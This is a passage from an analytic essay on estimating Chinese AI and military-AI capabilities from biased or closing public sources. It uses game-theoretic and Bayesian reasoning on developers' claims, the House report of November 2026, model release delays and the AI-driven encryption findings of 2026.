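Claims about such papers also tend to get stronger as others repeat them. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), published by Reuters on 31 July 2026, reported on a review of this literature carried out with the Jamestown Foundation. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) referred to advanced systems that "power military applications", although the evidence was still a collection of more than 80 papers and patent applications.

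### Tracing DeepSeek through the documents

DeepSeek's models are a good test case because they appear in documents from almost every step. An analyst can sort these documents by whether they describe ambitions, prototypes or systems in use.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in 2025, describes Chinese military researchers who want to use DeepSeek throughout the chain from sensors to commanders. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to respond to small, slow aircraft, according to a Reuters report in The Sunday Guardian. The filing shows that the university has described such a system, but not that anyone has built it.

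In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a prototype support vehicle, the P60, that runs on DeepSeek and drives itself at 50 kilometres per hour, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. DeepSeek-R1 had come out the month before, so Norinco had probably added a DeepSeek model to a vehicle it was already developing. The unveiling didn't show that any army unit had received a P60.

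Procurement records are evidence of purchases. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period in 2025, and private companies had won most of the contracts. According to Taiwan News, Reuters counted only about a dozen such tenders that year. Both figures are tiny beside the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's procurement site publishes every day. CNAS (2026) does, however, identify one customer as Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese company on a DeepSeek-powered system.

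The newest evidence comes from a November 2026 report by two US House committees. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) says the report shows that the PLA is "actively using" DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training. But the procurement records it describes are about servers the PLA "sought" for a command system. The committees also found that the PLA had explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks for software development.

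The clearest cases of actual use are mundane. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The institute is part of a state-owned aircraft company, not a military unit.

Chinese military authors have doubts about using DeepSeek in combat. Experts at an army academy considered R1 too large for small drones and found that the more compact V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

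Taken together, the documents make it very likely that some Chinese military staff use DeepSeek for paperwork and research, and fairly likely that cyber units train with it. None of them shows it working in a command post or in a weapon that is in service.

Analysts can also see the hardware in use and still know little about its AI. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs that could scout in packs. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had supplied them, according to DroneXL (2025), although state media had already shown armed robot dogs in Chinese drills. Those pictures prove that the PLA had robot dogs, but not that they could work together without an operator.

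### When a public source closes

Analysts have fewer such documents than they used to. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how much of the public record has closed. Jonah Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, interviewed specialists inside and outside government for the article. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China's main archive of academic journals. Some access returned in 2024, but not to certain journals related to national security. The German think tank MERICS found that Chinese ministries published 88% of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. Regulators also told data companies to restrict foreign access to patents and procurement documents, two of the main sources on military AI.

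Victor notes that analysts are comparing the present with the 2000s and early 2010s, an unusually open period. Conditions were far worse in the 1960s.

The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online either. They do not cite the documents individually because the documents are sensitive, but they invite questions about sources. Omitting the citations may protect what remains of the record, but it makes the findings harder to check.

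When a source closes, the analyst's first task is to find a substitute. Taiwan's defence ministry, for example, publishes its own reports of Chinese military activity nearby. Erickson, in *Studying a Closing China*, recommends reviewing the methods analysts used during earlier periods of isolation. Those methods had serious limits. In Mao's time the CIA relied on refugees in Hong Kong and smuggled newspapers, and failed to anticipate the economic catastrophe of the Great Leap Forward. A substitute is safest if it overlaps with the old source for a few years, so the analyst can check whether the two showed the same trends.

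If there is no good substitute for the missing records, the range around the estimate should widen every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the PLA published 1,000 AI-related requests in the last year on record, and that the number had been growing by 10 to 40% a year. Even if growth stays within those rates, the range is 1,100 to 1,400 after one year and about 1,330 to 2,740 after three. Reusing the last figure each year would hide this growing uncertainty.

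The closure is only weak evidence about what it conceals. Victor attributes the restrictions largely to Beijing's general concern with security and to Xi Jinping's concentration of power, and both would affect military records whether or not the projects were succeeding. Governments also hide bad news, as when China stopped publishing youth unemployment in 2023 after it reached a record 21.3%. Suppose Beijing would close a set of AI records 50% of the time if the projects were going well and 40% of the time if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so a closure would raise a 20% estimate that the projects were going well to only about 24%. A closure that affected one narrow subject and left similar ones open would be more informative, because a general policy would not explain it.

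### How long does it take to put a new model into use?

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in civilian AI is almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces need years to turn the technology into a battlefield advantage. It offers no measurements, but the obstacles it describes are real. Battlefield AI needs clean data, secure computers and clear rules about who may act on its advice, and it has to work with older equipment not designed for it. It may also have to run without a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

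The PLA's adoption of DeepSeek fits this view. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation still called that adoption "nascent", and a year later the House committees were still describing mostly servers, training and internal networks. But official public reports are slow to include new systems. The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, issued on 23 December 2025, covered events only up to the start of that year, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026). It therefore missed a new type of landing barge. An AI system that entered service in the summer of 2026 might not appear in such a report until the end of 2027.

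Hackers can adopt new models much faster, because they don't have to fit them into a weapon and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. Users of the attack tool Artex, for example, can connect a better model soon after it comes out. The main exception is an operation against a valuable, well-defended network, where a clumsy tool could expose access that took years to gain. Operators would probably test a new model on a practice network first, but that should take only weeks or months.

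An analyst should therefore use a different delay for each kind of system. Suppose an American company releases a model and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If American forces take 36 months to build such a model into a command system and the PLA takes 24, the PLA will have its version in service after 31 months, five months before the Americans. If hackers on both sides need only a month to start using a new model, the Chinese remain seven months behind. The measured lag between civilian models is thus a fairly good guide to the gap in hacking but not to the gap on the battlefield. Even in hacking, the lag disappears if Chinese operators can use the American model itself, as those on the Hong Kong servers did with Claude Code.

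## Weighing what a source gains from its report

People who report on Chinese AI tend to give estimates that suit their own interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", according to 80,000 Hours. Leading Chinese founders, whose companies are short of chips, say a lack of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind, as Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The measured lag is about seven months, which falls between the two estimates.

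An analyst can't ignore every source that stands to gain from its report, because few others know much. The prospect of gain moves the report's likelihood ratio towards 1, as boasting did in the earlier illustration. How far the ratio moves depends on whether the source could prove the claim and on who chose the test.

### Claims that cost nothing and cannot be checked

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean claims that are free to make and nobody can verify, such as an engineer's remark that his company has a very strong unreleased model. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an analyst can learn from such a claim when the source knows the truth and the analyst knows what the source wants.

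In the simplest version, the true capability θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The analyst wants an estimate equal to θ, while the source wants one equal to θ + b, where b is the source's bias, here 0.1. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the estimate and the value it wants.

Because of this conflict, the analyst can't rely on exact reports. If the analyst took the source's number at face value, the source would add 0.1. If the analyst then subtracted 0.1, the source would add 0.2, and so on. But the source may still be willing to say truthfully whether θ is "low" or "high".

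Let t be the boundary between the two. On hearing "low", the analyst knows only that θ is between 0 and t, and estimates the midpoint, t/2. On hearing "high", the analyst estimates (1 + t)/2. A source exactly at the boundary must like the two estimates equally, so the one it wants, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

This gives t = ½ − 2b, or 0.3. The source says "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and the analyst estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the true value is 0.2, the source would like the analyst to believe 0.3. It still says "low", because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so saying "high" would exaggerate more than it wants.

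*Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) gives the general condition that a source can use N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the source's bias. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, which still cut the analyst's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary between them falls to zero, so the source always says "high" and the analyst learns nothing.

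The message "low" is more informative than "high". Suppose the analyst wants to know whether θ is above 0.5. A source above 0.5 always says "high", and a source below 0.5 says it 40% of the time, so hearing "high" gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises the probability from 50% to 71%. Hearing "low" would rule out a θ above 0.5. A claim that goes against the source's interest therefore deserves more weight than one that serves it.

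The model assumes that the analyst knows the size of the bias and whether the engineer has seen the test results, but in practice analysts rarely know either. On the other hand, real claims can be more credible because the source often risks or gives up something by making them. A listed company that lies to its investors risks prosecution, and a company that was only boasting would avoid giving up sales. Chinese analysts should therefore have taken Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview more seriously than a press release about its power, although the decision also brought the company a lot of publicity.

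### Claims that the source could prove

Some sources can stay silent but cannot easily lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The developer of an open-weight model is close to this position, because anyone can download the model and check the developer's published test scores by rerunning the tests.

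Suppose companies' scores on some test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every company wants to look good. If readers assume that a silent company scored the average of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only the worst have nothing to gain from publishing. Readers should therefore take silence as a sign of a low score. For example, if a developer publishes its scores on most of the standard tests but leaves one out, the missing score was probably poor.

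Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the company may have no score to publish. Suppose half the companies never ran the test. The silent companies then include untested ones, which would average 50 if tested, and ones hiding a bad score. The average for the whole silent group is about 41, so any company that scored less than that looks better by staying silent. If 90% had run the test, the average would be 24. Silence about a test that every developer runs therefore suggests a much lower score than silence about an obscure one.

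The reasoning reverses if the source wants to look weak. A Chinese company that trained its model on smuggled chips, or that fears tighter export controls, might publish its mediocre results and keep its best ones to itself. Government rules can have the same effect. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies could release basic models freely but would have to submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Under such rules, a company might withhold a new model because it was disappointing or because it was unusually good.

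### Tests that the source chooses

A source can also choose a test that suits its interests and then report the result truthfully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both start with a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and decides how to investigate, but must report the result honestly.

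Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

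Suppose a Chinese developer wants an official to accept that its model matches the American frontier, and the official initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. The developer's best choice is a test that every frontier-level model passes and three-sevenths of weaker models also pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the official's estimate from 30% to exactly 50%. A failure would show that the model is below the frontier, because no frontier-level model fails.

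An official who insisted on a 90% probability would get a better test. The developer would need a test that only one in 21 weaker models passed, and its chance of persuading the official would fall from 60% to about 33%.

In practice, developers have more freedom than the prosecutor because they can run several tests and publish only the best result. A weaker model that takes five independent tests of the easier kind has a 94% chance of passing at least one. A published pass then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07, so it should barely change the official's mind. An evaluator can prevent this selective reporting by committing to its tests in advance, as CAISI did.

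### When states hide a capability and when they show it

Companies usually want to look strong, but governments have reasons both to display their strength and to hide it. A weapon can deter only an enemy that knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet announced it.

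Showing a weapon, however, gives the other side a chance to prepare. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability in peacetime if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it. A single software flaw fails the second condition because a target that learns of the flaw can repair it. A general ability to find new flaws meets both conditions better. A state with an excellent hacking model might therefore advertise the model but conceal the flaws it has found.

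A government can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. This makes appearances unreliable. He cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noticed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, in plain view, while American ships kept superior missiles inside their hulls. The Soviet ships looked more powerful but were probably weaker. Holmes also notes that secrecy makes weapons less effective, because crews who can't practise with them in realistic conditions tend to use them badly.

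The strongest reason to hide a capability is to surprise an adversary. In the autumn of 1950, American officials had to judge whether China would fight if United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. China had issued warnings but made few visible preparations, and the Americans concluded that it was bluffing. In late November they thought there were at most about 70,000 Chinese troops in Korea, facing more than 440,000 on the UN side. China had secretly moved in more than 300,000, marching them over mountain roads and hiding them by day. Their attack defeated the American offensive.

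Hiding its army seems a strange choice for China if it wanted to deter the Americans. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) explains it with a model in which one state makes a demand and a second state can accept it or fight. Before fighting, the second state can use resources to strengthen its forces. Suppose this would cut a strong opponent's chance of victory from 80% to 50% and a weak one's from 40% to 30%, and the second state values the resources as much as 20 percentage points. Strengthening is then worthwhile against a strong opponent but not a weak one. If the second state thinks the opponent is strong with probability q, the expected benefit is 30q + 10(1 − q) points, which is more than 20 only if q is above 50%.

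A strong state therefore gains on the battlefield if its enemy puts q below 50%. It may demand only what a weak state would demand, accepting a worse deal if the enemy agrees in return for an advantage if the enemy fights. An analyst who sees no display of strength can't conclude that the state is weak. The incentive to appear weak applies mainly when war is a real possibility. In ordinary competition, a government has more to gain from impressing allies and customers, and less from a surprise it may never use.

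### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

The table sets out the main incentives of people who make public claims about Chinese AI.

| Source | Gains from a high estimate | Gains from a low estimate | Claim against its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | Customers and investors | Less pressure for export controls, more state help | Telling customers that American models are better |
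| Chinese government | Prestige, foreign users, deterrence | Less pressure for export controls, surprise | Admitting that a favoured project failed |
| American developers | Support for curbs on Chinese rivals and for light regulation at home | Customers and investors | Telling customers that a free Chinese model is as good |
| Chip sellers | An argument that export controls have failed | An argument that selling to China is harmless | Saying that the controls work |
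| Security agencies | Larger budgets, less blame if China surprises them | Credit for policies that hold China back | Reporting that their own policy has failed |
| Legislators | Support for bans and new spending | Credit for American leadership | Conceding that a ban they want would do harm |
| Evaluators | Attention, demand for more testing | Approval from officials who want good news | Publishing a result that embarrasses a funder or client |

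Claims in the last column usually deserve more weight. Suppose a Chinese developer would describe its model as level with the American frontier 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were not. The boast has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises the estimated probability that the model is level from 50% to 60%. If the developer instead admits to being behind, the estimate falls from 50% to 20%. DeepSeek made such an admission when it acknowledged trailing by three to six months, but it lost little by doing so because customers could see from public tests that it was behind.

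But nearly every source in the table can gain from either a high or a low estimate. Although the Chinese founders who spoke of a two-year gap may have put off some customers, they also strengthened their case for more chips. thezvi observes that both admirers of China and American hawks want to hear that China has caught up. A source may also concede a small point to make a larger claim more believable. Looking at what the source is asking for often helps.

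Huang's interest is the clearest, because he can recommend the same chip sales whether he thinks China is close behind or harmless. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, he said that export controls had failed and proposed selling China more Nvidia chips. He has also dismissed concerns about Chinese open-weight models, telling Axios that excellent ones "should be used", according to CNAS (2026). Companies that download those models need chips to run them.

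A source with a stake in its report can still be right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, and the New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks says ethics officials approved. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June he put the American lead at six to nine months, which fits the tests well. It also reports that Stanford's AI Index, whose compilers have no obvious stake in the answer, suggested that China had largely erased the lead. That estimate fits the tests much less well, unless the index measures something narrower.

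Even a source that exposes other people's interests may have interests of its own. 80,000 Hours, which described Huang's and Sacks's incentives, is sympathetic to slowing AI development, and it argues in the same article that China keeps up only with American help. That conclusion makes slowing down look safer. This motive hardly matters for the article's facts about Sacks's holdings, which are easy to check, but it matters more for the claim that cutting off American help would keep China behind, which nobody can test in advance.

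### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model and published a technical report that put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. The company calculated this from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries.

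The figure is plausible for what it covers. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or roughly a sixth of its peak 8-bit speed, which is an unremarkable level of efficiency. Outsiders can count the parameters in the downloaded model but have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens.

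Many readers took the $5.6 million to be the cost of building a leading AI model from scratch. After DeepSeek released its R1 model the next month, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. thezvi says the mistake was to compare the computing cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. The fair comparison is with what those companies were spending to train a model, which 80,000 Hours puts at tens of millions of dollars. By that comparison, DeepSeek was still several times cheaper, but not several hundred times.

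In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* says that in April the House Select Committee on China stated that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips whose export to China was restricted. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reports that Nvidia replied that it followed the government's rules "to the letter" and that its large sales to Singapore reflected customers' billing addresses. Even if Nvidia's reply is true, it doesn't rule out smuggling by its customers.

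The estimates of $5.6 million and $1.6 billion are compatible. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have taken about 57 days. A company that owned 50,000 chips could have made that claim as truthfully as one that owned 2,048, so the training cost was almost no evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had.

DeepSeek gained from the misreading without having to lie. It looked brilliant to customers, and training on so few chips seemed so easy that export controls looked pointless. If its total spending had been close to $5.6 million, it would have had a strong reason to publish that too. Not publishing the total is only weak evidence that it was much higher, because few private companies publish their full costs.

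American politicians made equally loose comparisons in the other direction. At a House hearing in April 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte said that a new Google model reportedly achieved 98% of R1's performance for 3% of the cost, according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025), in *Transcript*. The 3% probably came from Google's comparison of the chips needed to run the two models, one for its own and 32 for R1. That comparison doesn't measure what either company spent on training.

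### The House report of November 2026

In April 2026 the House committees on homeland security and on China began investigating why American companies were using Chinese open-weight models. Their report, published on 20 November, makes 12 recommendations, including banning the models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The case for those measures is stronger if readers believe that Chinese models are capable, widely used and dangerous.

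Of the report's claims, the claim that Chinese models are dangerous gains the least credibility from appearing in it. When the investigation began, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the China committee, was already saying that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", as Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The final report concludes that the models' security can differ from that of others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committees would probably have reached that conclusion whatever they found, so a reader should judge it only by the evidence behind it, some of which may be in a classified annex. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect.

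The findings about who uses Chinese models are better supported, because the committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb uses an Alibaba model in customer support, DoorDash uses several Chinese models, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies had little reason to invent this for hostile committees. But three companies that the committees picked can't show how common the practice is.

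The report relies partly on OpenRouter for that, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this could "drastically understate" the total, because companies can also run the models on their own machines. But the figure could also overstate the Chinese share of the American market, because OpenRouter's records leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its customers are people who shop around.

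The committees' price comparison has a similar weakness. They found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but models differ greatly in how many tokens they use, so the same job may not cost 30 times as much. On Artificial Analysis's test of office work, the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind American ones at hacking. They rely partly on what appears to be Anthropic's test, in which GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview. That result could help or hurt Anthropic, because it supports action against Chinese rivals but also advertises a free alternative to its own products. The committees also cite CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, but that ranking doesn't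 compare it with the American frontier. Estimates that do compare Chinese models with the American frontier put the lag at anywhere from about four months to six or seven, so the committees' claim is reasonable but depends on the shorter estimates.

The report also concludes that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation closes about half the gap offers some support for this. Most of the direct evidence comes from American developers, who can see which accounts are querying their models and would benefit from a crackdown. Anthropic, for example, says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic could prove this by showing investigators its logs, so the claim is more credible than one nobody could check, but the logs would not show how much Alibaba's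 models improved as a result. The report also cites federal investigations, but their findings are not a second source if the investigators worked from the companies' logs.

The committees' most ambitious claim, made in the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The report cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and an article in which researchers at a state academy describe binding foreign users to Chinese technology. The researchers were probably not writing to alarm Americans, which makes the article more credible, but they may have wanted to impress their superiors, and they don't set policy.

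Chinese companies would have reasons to release open-weight models even without such a plan. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how wide use brings improvements that attract more users. Cheung and Wang see open release as a way for China to offset its shortage of computing power. The documents make it likely that Beijing wants foreign companies to use Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence that it plans to exploit those companies' dependence.

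The committees report DoorDash's statement that it treats everything a Chinese model produces as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. This doesn't help their case, because it suggests that companies can manage some of the risk without a ban. The committees therefore had no motive to invent the statement, and DoorDash almost certainly made it. But DoorDash had an obvious motive to reassure the committees, and its precautions may be less thorough than it claims.

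## Estimating what is being withheld

An adversary's best AI model is at least as capable as its best released one, and may be well ahead of it. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 implied that the American frontier was gaining almost 60 points a month, on a scale where a 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a task. If Chinese models improve at a similar rate and are released two months after their developers have them working, the best unreleased Chinese model is about 120 points above the best released one and has almost twice its odds of solving a task. If the delay is six months, it has about seven times the odds.

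### Correcting the lag for release delays

A developer's release delay is the time between having a model working in-house and letting the public use it. Suppose an American company has a model working in September and releases it in January, a delay of four months. A Chinese company has an equally capable model working the following May and releases it in July, a delay of two months. Outsiders see a lag of six months, from January to July, but the actual lag is eight months, from September to May.

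To get the lag between unreleased models, subtract each side's delay from its release date and compare the results:

(adversary's release − adversary's delay) − (own release − own delay) = public lag + own delay − adversary's delay

In the example, that is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 months. The table keeps the public lag at six months and varies the delays.

| Own delay | Adversary's delay | Correction | Lag between unreleased models |
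|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | +2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | −7 | −1 (adversary ahead) |

The correction is negative when the adversary holds its models back for longer than one's own companies do. The adversary is ahead only if its delay exceeds the sum of one's own delay and the public lag. An analyst in Beijing can use the same formula with a public lag of −6. In the original example, this gives −6 + 2 − 4 = −8.

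Longer delays in releasing one's own models can also look like progress by the adversary. If the lag between unreleased models stays at eight months and Chinese release delays stay at two, an increase in American delays from one month to four cuts the public lag from nine months to six. Chinese developers would seem to have gained three months, even though they had not improved any faster.

### How long developers hold models back

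American companies' release delays shrank for a while and then grew again. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Competition then pushed companies to release models soon after testing them. Buck and Anders guess that the information a safety researcher gets from working inside an AI company is now about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That guess covers all kinds of inside information, so it is only a loose guide to release delays.

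In 2026 safety concerns lengthened the delays. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic was using its Mythos model internally by 24 February and still had not released it to the public four months later. Anthropic did publish test results within weeks, so outsiders had some idea of what the model could do.

The government then added its own delays. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The controls on Fable ended within a month. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a reported memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks, according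 to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. A June executive order also set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

Some American models may never be released. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The formula doesn't work for a model that is never released, because there is no release date to correct.

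The evidence on Chinese delays is thinner. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) reports that by 18 February 2026 users of DeepSeek's chatbot had noticed what might have been V4. The chatbot's replies gave its context window as a million tokens, nearly eight times the previous model's. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If the chatbot was running V4, DeepSeek had the model for roughly two months or more before releasing it, though the company may have improved it in the meantime.

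Z.ai used to publish a model's weights within hours of launching it, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners controlled access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai must have had the model working before it announced it, so the planned gap between having a working model and releasing its weights was at least two weeks.

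Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has since pushed back later releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The delay belongs in the correction only if Z.ai has finished models that it lacks the chips to serve to customers. If the shortage is slowing training instead, those models do not exist yet.

Chinese developers probably have more reason to release quickly. Buck and Anders argue that a company with a secure lead can delay release, and no Chinese company has one. Chinese developers also need customers. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But Chinese law slows releases by requiring AI services for the public to pass a security review and register before launch.

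Beijing may soon make the delays longer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The sources did not know when or whether any limits would take effect. If ordinary Chinese customers could still use a restricted model, American analysts could probably find a way to try it, but they would lose the advantages of running the weights on their own machines.

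On this evidence, a reasonable range for release delays in 2026 is one to four months for American developers and half a month to three months for Chinese ones. With a public lag of seven months, the lag between unreleased models could be as short as 7 + 1 − 3 = 5 months or as long as 7 + 4 − 0.5 = 10.5 months. For now, allowing for release delays makes the estimate much less certain, but using the midpoints of the two ranges adds less than a month to it.

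The dates are somewhat better for one pair of models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models performed about equally well on ExploitBench. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally in February, so the lag measured from then was five to six months, minus however long Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before announcing it.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

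In December 2026 the public learned of an important advance that American companies had been discussing privately with the government since the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

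The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, reported on 4 December that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours of a broken cipher began circulating online. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

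On 2 December the NSA publicly warned that the companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information. It urged operators of military and intelligence networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a calmer joint statement saying that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

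Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that they used unreleased models and withheld both their methods and the dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate exactly how long the discoveries stayed secret, but it was roughly three to six months if the private talks began between June and September.

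The best earlier public clue for an observer in Beijing came on 28 July, when Anthropic announced that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the company shared the findings with the US government before publishing them.

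An analyst could infer from this that Anthropic was serious about using AI to attack encryption, that its models were good at it, and that the government was seeing results before the public did. It was weaker evidence that anyone had found a flaw in encryption people rely on. Suppose the analyst had thought there was a 10% chance of such a secret finding, and that an announcement like Anthropic's was 2.5 times as likely with such a finding as without one. The estimate would have risen to about 22%. That would justify a closer look, and perhaps an early start on replacing China's own encryption.

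Another clue was an executive order earlier in the year that moved the deadline for federal agencies to adopt post-quantum encryption from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. This clue was ambiguous because worry about quantum computers would explain the order just as well.

The clearest public sign came only on 30 November, when Anthropic published research in which an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. Even that could have misled an observer about what the companies were hiding. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the NSA's warning two days later concerned a different discovery.

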